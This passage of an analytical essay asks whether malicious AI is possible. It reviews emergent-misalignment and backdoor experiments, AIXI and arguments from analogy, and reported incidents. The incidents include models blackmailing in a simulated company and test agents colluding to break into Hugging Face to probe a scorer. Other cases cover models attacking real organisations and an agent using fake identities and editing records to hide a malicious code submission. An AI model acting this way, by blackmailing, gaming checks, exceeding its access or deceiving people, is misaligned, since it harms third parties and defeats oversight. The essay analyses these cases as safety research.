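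Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so extra training on code was not the cause. Other models were trained on the same flawed code, but in their examples the user had asked for it in order to teach a computer security class. These models also gave almost no malicious answers. The result therefore depended on whether the assistant seemed to be betraying the user, not only on the flaws in the code.

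The researchers also compared the model with a "jailbroken" one, trained to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken model was more willing to help with such requests but much less likely to volunteer malicious opinions, so training on flawed code did more than remove the model's safeguards. In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a certain phrase. The resulting model gave malicious answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal without it, so an ordinary test could miss the problem.

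In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the model. They separated its internal activity into thousands of patterns, called features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style, and compared how active these were before and after harmful training. One feature stood out, which they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening it made a normal model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in a model that had become malicious improved that model's behaviour.

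Wang and colleagues also found the effect after training on bad advice about health, law and car repair, and in models that had never had safety training. In a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before it answers, some of those thoughts mentioned a "bad boy" persona. But training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the helpful assistant.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different models and data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then malicious or harmful, while about 99% were still coherent. The effect appeared even in a very small model, with half a billion parameters. This is a problem for Kruel's reasoning, because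 the training damaged the models' apparent goals without making them incompetent. The finding doesn't refute his conclusion, since none of these models could have taken over the world.

These experiments all began with data that researchers had made harmful on purpose. In an experiment at Anthropic, the harmful behaviour arose in a way closer to an accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared. As with the class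 on computer security, the effect seems to depend on what the behaviour implies about the character doing it.

The effect of training on insecure code varies greatly between models. Dickson (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, trained nine open models on such code and found misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, compared with 0.07% before the training. Most of the experiments also measured models' answers to questions rather than their actions. A model that praises Nazis in one answer and gives a good recipe in the next does not have a stable goal, and may be more like an actor who keeps slipping into the wrong role than a malicious agent. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiments is stronger evidence, because there the model behaved as the character would.

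The argument by analogy depends on machines resembling malicious humans, but this research suggests a plausible causal link from malicious humans to a language model's behaviour. Malicious people write things and other people write about them. The model learns to predict this text and forms an internal pattern for such characters, which a small amount of further training can then activate. Pinker's objection does not rule out this link, because a model can learn how a vengeful man talks without having the hormones that made him vengeful. The link also partly answers the sceptic of 2014, because nobody programmed GPT-4o to be villainous, although the researchers did choose the flawed code used to train it further.

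The experiments that strengthened or suppressed the toxic persona are good evidence that this pattern influences what the model says. It is less certain that the pattern came from human text, because this is inferred from the passages that activate it. To test this directly, researchers would have to train one model with text about malicious people and another without it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*, training models from scratch on different mixtures of documents. Extra stories about badly behaved AIs made the models behave worse, while extra stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. If descriptions of human malice work in the same way, developers could make models less likely to learn malice from human text by changing the training data.

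An AI trained without any human text would have neither human malice nor human kindness to imitate. Byrnes expects this kind of system to be ruthless.

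## Other ways of showing that something is possible

Malicious humans exist, so malicious intelligent agents are possible. The argument from human existence is disputable only where it moves from people to machines, and some other arguments avoid that step. A hostile AI might be possible because we can coherently imagine one, or because we can define one mathematically. One can also reason from people to machines more carefully than the commenters of 2014 did, by asking which similarities between the two matter.

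### Imagining a hostile AI

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew and refuses to let the last astronaut back in. Audiences easily imagine this. But people can also imagine impossible things, so the film doesn't prove that an unfriendly AI is possible or make the argument from malicious humans unnecessary.

But people also seem to imagine impossible things. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) therefore separated several meanings of "conceivable". Something is negatively conceivable if we can't rule it out by reasoning alone, and positively conceivable if we can imagine a situation in which it is true. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so the conjecture and its denial are both negatively conceivable for us, although one of them is impossible.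 Imagining a newspaper that announces an exception doesn't make the denial positively conceivable, because we haven't imagined the exception itself.

Chalmers also distinguished what seems conceivable at first from what would still seem conceivable after ideal reasoning. He thought first impressions were an imperfect guide to possibility, but that positive ones rarely mislead if they survive careful thought. Film audiences mostly have only first impressions of HAL, so their finding HAL conceivable is imperfect evidence that such an AI is possible.

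In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that we learn about unrealised possibilities by imagining worlds that contain them. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri, in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, explain that this takes a good deal of detail. To imagine a world with a perfect being in it, for example, one has to imagine what else is true of the being, such as whether it ever took human form.

Peter van Inwagen accepted a standard like Yablo's and thought that people often fail to meet it. He doubted that we can know what is possible in matters remote from everyday life, though he had no doubts about ordinary possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left or that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. One of his examples is a three-inch sheet of solid iron that is transparent to visible light. We can picture a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for inventing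 it and holding up something that looks like glass. Van Inwagen replied that this scene leaves open whether transparent iron exists in the imagined world. He thought that imagining transparent iron would take the level of detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity.

HAL is much like the iron in the Nobel speech. The audience sees a red light and hears a calm voice, but imagines nothing about how the computer reaches its decisions. The scenes would look and sound the same if a hidden person were speaking HAL's lines.

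A simpler machine is easier to imagine in detail. Suppose a programmer writes software for a warehouse robot that searches through sequences of movements, predicts the result of each, and performs the one most likely to kill a certain worker. A programmer could specify every step, and planning programs already search in this way. A hostile machine of modest ability therefore seems conceivable even by van Inwagen's standard. A hostile superintelligence is harder to imagine, because anyone who could imagine in detail how it invents a new science would have invented the science themselves. A kind superintelligence is hard to imagine for the same reason.

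*Modal epistemology made concrete* defends Yablo's standard against van Inwagen. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri object to an assumption behind van Inwagen's reasoning, that something is possible if and only if it is true in some possible world. They think it is far from obvious that any possible worlds exist. They start instead from Timothy Williamson's theory that we learn what is possible by working out what would happen if something were the case. They use it to defend a thesis that is weaker than van Inwagen's but strong enough to support his caution about arguments from exotic possibilities.

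We also learn little about the laws of nature by imagining things. Conceivability may support metaphysical possibility, which philosophers often treat as the widest kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the traditional definition of metaphysical possibility as truth in at least one possible world. That world can have different physics from ours, so malicious humans are better evidence than conceivability of what is physically possible.

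### Similarity to something actual

The philosopher Sonia Roca-Royes starts from experience instead of imagination. In *Similarity and Possibility* (2017), she proposed that we learn what could happen to one thing from what has happened to other things like it. For a china cup, the reasoning would go like this:

1. Another cup broke.
2. So it was possible for that cup to break.
3. This cup is like the other one in the respects that matter to breaking.
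4. So this cup can break too.

The first cup broke in the real world, so the conclusion is about physical possibility, not just what we can imagine. If we replace the first cup with a bookkeeper who stole from her employer, and the second with an AI that manages a company's accounts, we get a form of the human existence argument. Premise 3 is then much harder to defend than for cups.

The philosopher Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) sets two main conditions for a plausible argument by analogy. First, in the known case, there must be a clear connection between the features that the two cases share and the feature we want to carry over. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, which requires that no critical difference between the cases prevents it.

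Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets shows what can go wrong. Reid noted that the other planets circle the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that some have moons. He thought it not unreasonable to suppose that they too have living inhabitants. But having a moon does little to explain why there is life on Earth, and the other planets differ from ours in things that matter far more, such as oceans. A similar argument succeeded in the 1930s, when a pharmacologist gave a new drug to mice and saw their tails curl into an S shape, which until then only morphine had caused. He correctly guessed that the drug would also relieve pain. The curled tail was a good sign because, like pain relief, it came from the drug's effect on the nervous system.

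The bookkeeper and the AI share several features that are connected with theft:

- Both choose actions by predicting the results, so either could find a plan that includes stealing.
- Both can work out what other people know, including what an auditor is likely to miss.
- Both may have a target that they can't always reach honestly.
- Both have access to the accounts.

A human and an AI may also both write good English and understand jokes. These similarities make the AI seem more human, but they have little to do with theft.

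There are also differences that could block the inference:

- The bookkeeper wants a bigger house, while the AI may want nothing that money can buy.
- She keeps the same wishes for years. An AI that starts afresh with every task may have no plan that lasts long enough for a fraud.
- The AI's makers trained it to follow instructions and can retrain it if it doesn't.
- She fears prison and would be ashamed to face her colleagues, and the AI may have no such feelings.

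Because of the first difference, we can't infer from human greed that an AI could be greedy, but an AI with orders to show a profit might still steal from suppliers without wanting anything for itself. The second depends on how the company runs the system, and disappears if the AI has a long memory and works on the accounts all year. The third matters only as far as the training succeeds. The last is a reason to think an AI would be more likely to steal, since fear and shame help keep bookkeepers honest.

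We therefore have to ask whether there is a critical difference between humans and a particular system, not "AI" in general. An emulation of the bookkeeper's brain would clearly not differ critically from a human, while a program that only plays Go would. Most of the machines that people worry about lie somewhere between the two.

A critic could also say that the comparison is redundant. To know which similarities matter, we have to know what leads an agent to steal, and if we know that, we can examine the AI directly without comparing it to the bookkeeper. This seems right for a system that engineers understand well. For one they don't understand, the comparison at least suggests what to look for.

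Wallner (2023), in *The Problem of Modal Epistemic Friction, Similarity, Essence and Induction*, raises the related difficulty that a method for discovering what is possible needs constraints, or it will count too much as possible. Anand Vaidya and Wallner had already argued that several rival methods, including conceivability, need help from knowledge of essences (what makes a thing the kind of thing it is). Wallner argues that the problem also arises for Roca-Royes's method. People need little theory in everyday life, where a child who has seen plenty of cups knows that they break without knowing anything about porcelain, but nobody has comparable experience with highly capable AI.

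Roca-Royes acknowledges that her account has limits. It doesn't cover knowledge of what is necessary, so it can't show that anything is impossible. A sceptic who has never heard of an AI embezzling can't use this method to conclude that an AI never could. *Inductive Knowability of the Modal* (Roca-Royes 2023) argues that some of the method's limits are virtues. This is easy to believe about superintelligence, because nothing like it has ever existed and a method that relies on similar cases should tell us little about it.

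### AIXI

A mathematical model can show that something is possible without relying on a similar case. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, his model of an ideal agent, around 2000. In each cycle, the agent performs an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to maximize its total reward over all the cycles.

AIXI doesn't know what kind of world it is in. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and drops the programs that disagree with its experience so far. It gives the shorter ones more weight, which is a mathematical form of the advice to prefer simple explanations. A program q with a length of ℓ(q) bits has a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight of a whole possible history, w, is the sum for all the programs that would produce that history if the agent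 took those actions:

w = Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

In cycle k, AIXI chooses its action as follows:

a(k) = arg max<sub>a(k)</sub> Σ<sub>o(k), r(k)</sub> … max<sub>a(m)</sub> Σ<sub>o(m), r(m)</sub> [r(k) + … + r(m)] × w

"Arg max" means the action that maximizes the expression after it, and Σ means a sum over the observations and rewards the agent might receive. AIXI considers each action it could take now and every future that might follow, assuming that it will also choose the best action in each later cycle up to the last. For each action, it multiplies the total reward in each possible future by that future's weight and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest sum.

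Suppose that AIXI is in its last cycle, that it can press a left or a right button, and that only two programs fit its experience. (Real programs would be much longer.) The first program is 3 bits long, so its weight is 1/8, and it gives a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The second is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32, and it gives a reward of 0 for the left button and 2 for the right. The left button is then worth 1 × 1/8 = 0.125 and the right is worth 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625, so AIXI presses the left. If the second program gave a reward of 10 for the right button, that button would be worth about 0.31 and AIXI would press it instead.

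If the right button also released poison gas into a room full of people, the sums would stay the same, because the formula contains only rewards and program lengths. AIXI would avoid the gas only if releasing it lowered the reward. AIXI is therefore a clear model of an indifferent agent.

### Armstrong's argument from ideal agents

The first stage of Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis concerns agents that exist only in theory, and AIXI supports it. In his 2012 draft, he called AIXI the best possible agent, apart from a finite constant, for whatever utility function we plug into it. If this is right, an agent of the highest intelligence can have any goal that we can write as a utility function, and the thesis seems trivially true for theoretical agents.

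A commenter on the draft pointed out that AIXI, as Hutter defined it, maximises a reward signal it receives, not a quantity in the outside world. The programs it considers may describe the world in different terms, one as atoms and another as patterns of light, so there is no fixed place in them to look for paperclips. The commenter added that this problem is hard to fix. Armstrong accepted the correction and said he would see what he could rescue.

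The mistake affects the claim about "any goal" more than the claim about danger. If AIXI is rewarded for each paperclip a camera counts, it might put a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera. It would not be a paperclip maximiser, but it would have a motive to get rid of anyone who might take the photograph away, provided it could predict that this would protect its reward.

The claim that AIXI is the best possible agent is also weaker than it once seemed. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of programs. With an unlucky choice of language, AIXI may be convinced from the start that trying anything new leads to disaster, and never find out otherwise.

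A larger problem is that no computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine which programs never finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this. Hutter defined a version called AIXItl that a computer could run in principle, because it limits the length of the programs and the time each may take, but it would be far too slow in practice. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs of 100 bits, roughly the space that twelve letters of text take up. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to make one decision.

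Armstrong tried to get from the ideal agent to a feasible one with a thought experiment. We imagine a super-agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal, G. Its task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would serve G as well as possible. The super-agent can't exist, but a design that works would work no matter who thought of it. If the super-agent could succeed, a highly intelligent real-world AI with goal G is possible.

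He then argued that anyone who denies this for a particular goal must believe that no human society could design such an AI, even with a million years and vast resources, that no alien society could either, that no pattern of rewards could train one, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce one. Armstrong found all of these claims extraordinary. He considered the thesis established for theoretical agents until someone names a goal for which it fails and gives strong arguments that it does.

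The weakness is that the super-agent can find a good design only if one exists. If we asked it for the best possible perpetual motion machine, it would design something that runs for a long time and then stops. Similarly, the best feasible AI for some goal might be rather stupid. The thought experiment makes this hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips, but doesn't prove it false.

Asking critics to name the impossible goal is also a problem because it presumes that things are possible until someone proves otherwise. Van Inwagen argued against this presumption. He imagined a "knowno", a being who knows that there is no perfect being. Suppose a perfect being by definition exists in every possible world if it exists in any. A knowno and a perfect being each sound possible. But if there is a knowno in some possible world, there is no perfect being in that world and so none in any.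 At most one of them is possible, yet under the presumption we would accept both as possible.

The mathematical argument is strongest for one entry on Armstrong's list, where it uses evidence from malicious humans. Under this entry, a critic would have to deny that a wealthy human society, counted as a single intelligent agent, could effectively pursue the goal G if it badly wanted to. For many harmful goals that denial is plainly false, because states at war have organised millions of people to destroy an enemy.

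### The dispute over AIXI in 2014

Another commenter in the 2014 thread answered the sceptic by citing AIXI, rather than the psychopath, as an example of something dangerously unfriendly. He offered to download an approximation of it, give it access to an entire university server and publish the logs of its misbehaviour.

Others doubted there would be much to publish. One thought the program would need too much computing power to do anything interesting. Another expected it to drop a rock on itself out of curiosity long before it became dangerous, though it might overwrite some files that somebody cared about. The commenter who had made the offer also expected little to happen, because he had no particular reward in mind and not enough computing power. He was confident only that the program would not suddenly develop a moral sense.

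The sceptic was not persuaded, because people were already running approximations of AIXI and the world had not been destroyed. When someone objected that these programs were harmless only because they were weak, the sceptic asked for an example of innate unfriendliness rather than of a program that barely runs. The sceptic said the test would be easy to do safely on a virtual machine, and had yet to see evidence that AIXI would do something destructive in pursuit of a goal that isn't obviously destructive.

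The best-known approximation is in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), by Joel Veness and colleagues. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors that a computer can handle efficiently. Their agent samples possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones, rather than examining every one. Without being told the rules, it learned several small games by trial and error, including noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it could sense only part of its surroundings.

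Veness and colleagues' results support a modest version of the case for AIXI. A single general design learned to pursue different rewards in different games without anyone programming a strategy for each. But the agent only played simple games such as Pac-Man, so the results don't demonstrate unfriendliness to people. As one critic in the thread said, such approximations were far too weak to be dangerous. The critic also dismissed them as systems that predict their surroundings by trying random programs, but Veness's agent uses random samples to plan.

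The two sides also argued about whether more computing power would make an agent like AIXI dangerous. The arithmetic for AIXItl suggests that computing power alone wouldn't, because each additional bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs. A dangerous agent of this kind would need better methods, and AIXI's equations don't show whether any exist. The critic thought programmers would have to specify what a practical AI thinks about and how. The AIXI enthusiast replied that such software would be narrow and therefore safe. Today's language models fit neither description, since they handle many kinds of tasks and nobody specified a method for each.

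The sceptic also asked how AIXI could realise that it is in a box when it can't conceive of its own existence. AIXI's formula treats the agent as standing outside the world it is trying to predict. AIXI can learn that its rewards stop after certain actions, but it has no accurate idea of itself as a machine that a hammer could smash. This makes it a poor model of an AI that lies to its owners because it knows they could switch it off. A human criminal is a better model in this respect, because he knows that he has a body and that the police can lock him up.

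### One system with both properties

The sceptic's best objection, though, was that nobody has shown that one machine could be both a persuasive speaker and a relentless optimiser like AIXI.

The complaint is logically sound. Some things are liquid and some things are wine bottles, but a liquid wine bottle is impossible, to use van Inwagen's example. If more than half of all AI systems were persuasive and more than half were relentless, at least one would have to be both. But if we know only that some system is persuasive and some system is relentless, we can't conclude that any system is or could be both.

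The conflict may also be hard to notice. In a puzzle that goes back to the philosopher José Benardete, infinitely many grim reapers are waiting for a man who is alive at noon. The first will kill him at 1 pm if he is still alive, the second at 12:30, the third at 12:15, and so on. The man can't survive past noon, because at any later moment some reaper would already have killed him. But no reaper can have killed him, because an earlier one would always have done it first. So the whole group is impossible, even though each reaper seems possible on its own.

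An actual thing can't have incompatible properties, so a successful con artist partly answers the sceptic. In 1925 Victor Lustig posed as a French official and sold the Eiffel Tower to a scrap dealer, which shows that one person can be persuasive, plan ahead and be willing to ruin someone for money.

But Lustig was not as relentless as AIXI. He also wanted good meals, rest and company, and could decide he had stolen enough. Asahara was more single-minded and persuaded thousands of people to follow him, but he too had other wishes. Humans show that a fair amount of persuasiveness is compatible with a fair amount of determination, but not that a machine could have unlimited amounts of either or both.

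A critic might suspect that pursuing a goal relentlessly interferes with skill at dealing with people. A salesman who tries to close the deal with every sentence soon becomes unbearable, and someone with ordinary wishes may be better at guessing what will please a customer. The first worry is easy to answer, because an optimiser that cares only about the final sale has reason to be relaxed and friendly for months if this works better. The second is more serious, and resembles Railton's suggestion that understanding people may be connected with caring about them. However, the research on dark traits found that people who use others are not much worse at working out what others think and feel.

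The sceptic could also say that the conflict is in the engineering. A language model learns to continue text, whereas AIXI plans by examining every future, and perhaps nobody can build one machine that does both. But engineers could connect two machines, an optimiser that chooses what to make someone believe and a language model that writes the messages. Armstrong used the same approach when he connected an Oracle to an AI of human ability.

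An optimiser connected to a speaker could not compare every possible message, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10<sup>60</sup> strings of twenty words. It would have to choose from a short list that the speaker suggests, and a speaker with a mild character might never suggest a cruel message. The optimiser could still pick the most effective lie on the list. How dangerous the pair would be therefore depends on the speaker as well as on the optimiser and its goal.

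Evidence since 2014 makes it hard to maintain that eloquence and long-range planning belong to incompatible kinds of machine. Language models have out-persuaded champion debaters and have also worked through long attacks on simulated networks. These tests did not examine what an AI would want.

The different ways of arguing support different kinds of possibility:

| Standard | What it supports | What it assumes | How it can fail |
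|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivability | Logical possibility, and metaphysical possibility if we imagine enough detail | Careful imagining is a guide to what is possible | The imagined case leaves out the difficult part or hides a contradiction |
| Similarity to a malicious human | Physical possibility of similar harm by a particular AI | The AI shares the features that led the human to do harm | A critical difference, such as having no lasting goals |
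| AIXI | Logical possibility of an ideal agent that is indifferent to people | The definition captures what we mean by intelligence | No computer can run it, and it has no accurate idea of itself |
| Approximations of AIXI | Practical possibility of weak general reward-maximisers | Success in small games reflects a general ability | The method may never become powerful enough to be dangerous |
| Deductive form of the human existence argument | Physical possibility of a machine that acts as a malicious human does | Human malice consists in how a physical system works, and people could in principle build another system that works the same way | A critic rejects one of these assumptions |

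## AI systems that have already caused harm

Because anything that has happened is possible, a single recorded case of an AI doing harm is stronger evidence than a comparison with human criminals or an equation for an ideal agent. It also shows that such a system is possible in practice, since people built one. But the same event can be described in several ways, and some descriptions need much more evidence than others.

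Suppose a pharmacist's assistant harms a customer by giving her the wrong pills. If the pharmacist had told him to check every prescription, he also went against instructions. If he swapped the pills so that he could sell the right ones himself, he was pursuing a goal of his own. If he wanted the customer to suffer, he wished her ill. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others. An assistant who swaps the pills for money, knowing she would be harmed, still counts as malicious, although he may wish nobody ill.

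### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment" had no real victims. VentureBeat reports that the researchers placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read company email and act without asking anyone. The researchers then threatened the models' goals or continued existence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes one scenario, in which a model playing a company's assistant reads in an email that an employee is having an affair with a colleague. The employee may get in the way of the model's objective, and the model threatens to reveal the affair.

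*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, Fortune, 2025) reports that some models that would normally refuse harmful requests lied, evaded safeguards or tried to steal company secrets when they had no ethical way to reach their goals. Anthropic's researchers thought that such consistent results across developers pointed to a fundamental risk rather than one company's mistake.

The scenario was artificial. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, Anthropic admits in its supplementary material that the story left the model no other way to meet its goal and put it under strong pressure. An assistant in a real office could complain to a manager, or might never notice the one useful email among thousands of others. We therefore can't infer from the 96% rate in this story how often a model would blackmail anyone at work.

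The study shows that models can choose blackmail when nobody has asked for it. It is weaker evidence that they had goals of their own, because the researchers supplied the objective, which itself gave the models a reason to avoid being shut down before completing it. The models could also have used the employee's affair for blackmail without any ill will towards the employee.

### The attack on Hugging Face

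In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

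OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate running copy of a model, on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. But the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets may be impossible to break into through the specified weakness.

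Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and began dividing the work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they accessed private records and shared them. On 13 July the company locked out the agents that were still active.

The agents had already found a way to work out the data they were supposed to bring back, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer, and less to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 it seemed to be the main motive. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't running the check that the agents feared, so they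 could have submitted the data and passed without the attack.

There is strong evidence that the agents did harm and did so against instructions. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. But Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

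It is harder to say whether the agents had a goal of their own. They seem to have been trying to pass their test, which OpenAI also wanted, but OpenAI wanted them to pass it legitimately. Some also ran experiments to help other agents, even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. Nobody had asked them to do this in the test, although one researcher noted that their training had included collaboration in certain cases. The evidence therefore suggests that the agents had goals OpenAI did not intend, but not that they had an independent ambition such as taking control of Hugging Face.

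The records contain no clear sign of ill will. The agents would presumably have left the company alone if they had expected to find their clues somewhere else. They resemble indifferent agents, except that some wrote that the attack was unethical and still took part. If we count passing the test as one of their own goals, they are similar to the pharmacist's assistant who swaps pills for money.

The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. There was far too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warned that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they had no time to check the list of motives in detail. They also had no access to the other model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The break-in itself is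 not in doubt, since Hugging Face has published its own account.

### Two more cases from tests of hacking skill

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, the earliest from April, versions of Anthropic's model Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

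Anthropic had asked Claude to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, and had told it that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests, it did have access. The three models involved behaved differently when they came across real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it carried on.
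- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded later that the target was real, and stopped.

These models caused harm, but they probably did not disobey their instructions. Anthropic had told them to attack and had set no limits on where they could look. An actor who fires a gun he believes is a harmless prop may likewise kill someone without disobeying the director. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values.

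This is a reasonable reading of the research model's behaviour, and perhaps of Mythos 5's. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in two of its four runs that model decided the real company must be part of the exercise, which looks more like an excuse than a misunderstanding. Anthropic is also judging its own product, although it was discussing an independent review with METR. None of the models seems to have wanted to harm the organisations, and Mythos 5 was unaware of one company that its software affected.

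The third case looks the most like a human crime. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of two hacking exercises with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so this case is mainly evidence of attempted harm.

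AISI concluded that the agent deceived people as a by-product of trying to complete its exercise. Nobody had given it instructions for or against deceiving people. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs an agent took unsanctioned actions even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly.

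If Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer was a real person, it was deceiving him to get what it wanted, as a con artist does, but it may have thought that he and the fake identities were all part of the exercise. AISI wrote in its technical paper, in a passage Willison quotes on his blog, that it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Either way, the agent sought the maintainer's approval and showed no wish to hurt him.

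The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry-wide pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". There is some evidence of a wider problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because only its newest model stopped. But in September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The attacks were simulated, so they had no victims.

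### The comparison with ape language

People tend to explain these events as they would a burglary, by asking what the culprit wanted. Summerfield and colleagues at AISI warned against this a year before the institute's own tests went wrong. They compared research on AI "scheming", which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

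A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to describe something new. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from another chimpanzee, Nim, but when he recorded Nim's lessons and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's most famous "sentences" was 16 signs long and only begged for an orange. After Terrace published his results, funding for the research dried up.

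Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, which relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models as if they had human beliefs and desires. For example, some researchers told a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down. When it didn't always shut down, they wrote that it was trying to avoid shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way if it learned that another was better, but this wouldn't seem sinister.

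They also compared a model to an accomplished actor. An actor can play a gangster and invent new crimes for him on stage, but we can't tell from the performance what the actor believes or how he behaves at home. On this view, the model in the blackmail study was playing its part in the story.

Anecdotes may be good enough when we are worried about the worst case, because one example can show that something is possible. Summerfield and colleagues answered the appeal to the worst case with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. We can't tell whether she is cheating or made a mistake unless we see whether she does it repeatedly. This is a good answer if the question is about motives or frequency, but it is less relevant to possibility. An example does have to be described correctly to show that something is possible. The chimpanzee Washoe's signing of "water bird" doesn't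 show that a chimpanzee can invent a name if she was only signing "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. By contrast, the claim that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face is true whatever the agents had in mind.

Some of the other criticisms also don't apply to the attack. Nobody wrote a story that led the agents to Hugging Face, and the behaviour of 700 agents is more than an anecdote. But the behaviour arose in a test with many impossible tasks, and the investigation did not cover how it developed in training or what the agents would have done in other circumstances. Finding out would require controlled experiments, as Summerfield and colleagues recommended.

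They were also less worried about models that can scheme but have no tendency to. They argued that if a model complies fully with instructions, people can tell it what to do. The Hugging Face attack makes this less reassuring, because the agents had clear instructions about which method to use and put enormous effort into getting around them. The cases at Anthropic and AISI are weaker evidence on this point, since neither organisation had set such clear limits.

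The actor analogy raises doubts about a model's goals and feelings, but it matters less once the model has access to real systems, because the model can then do real harm while playing a role. A sane actor also stops when he sees that his co-star is really hurt. Anthropic's research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 did not.

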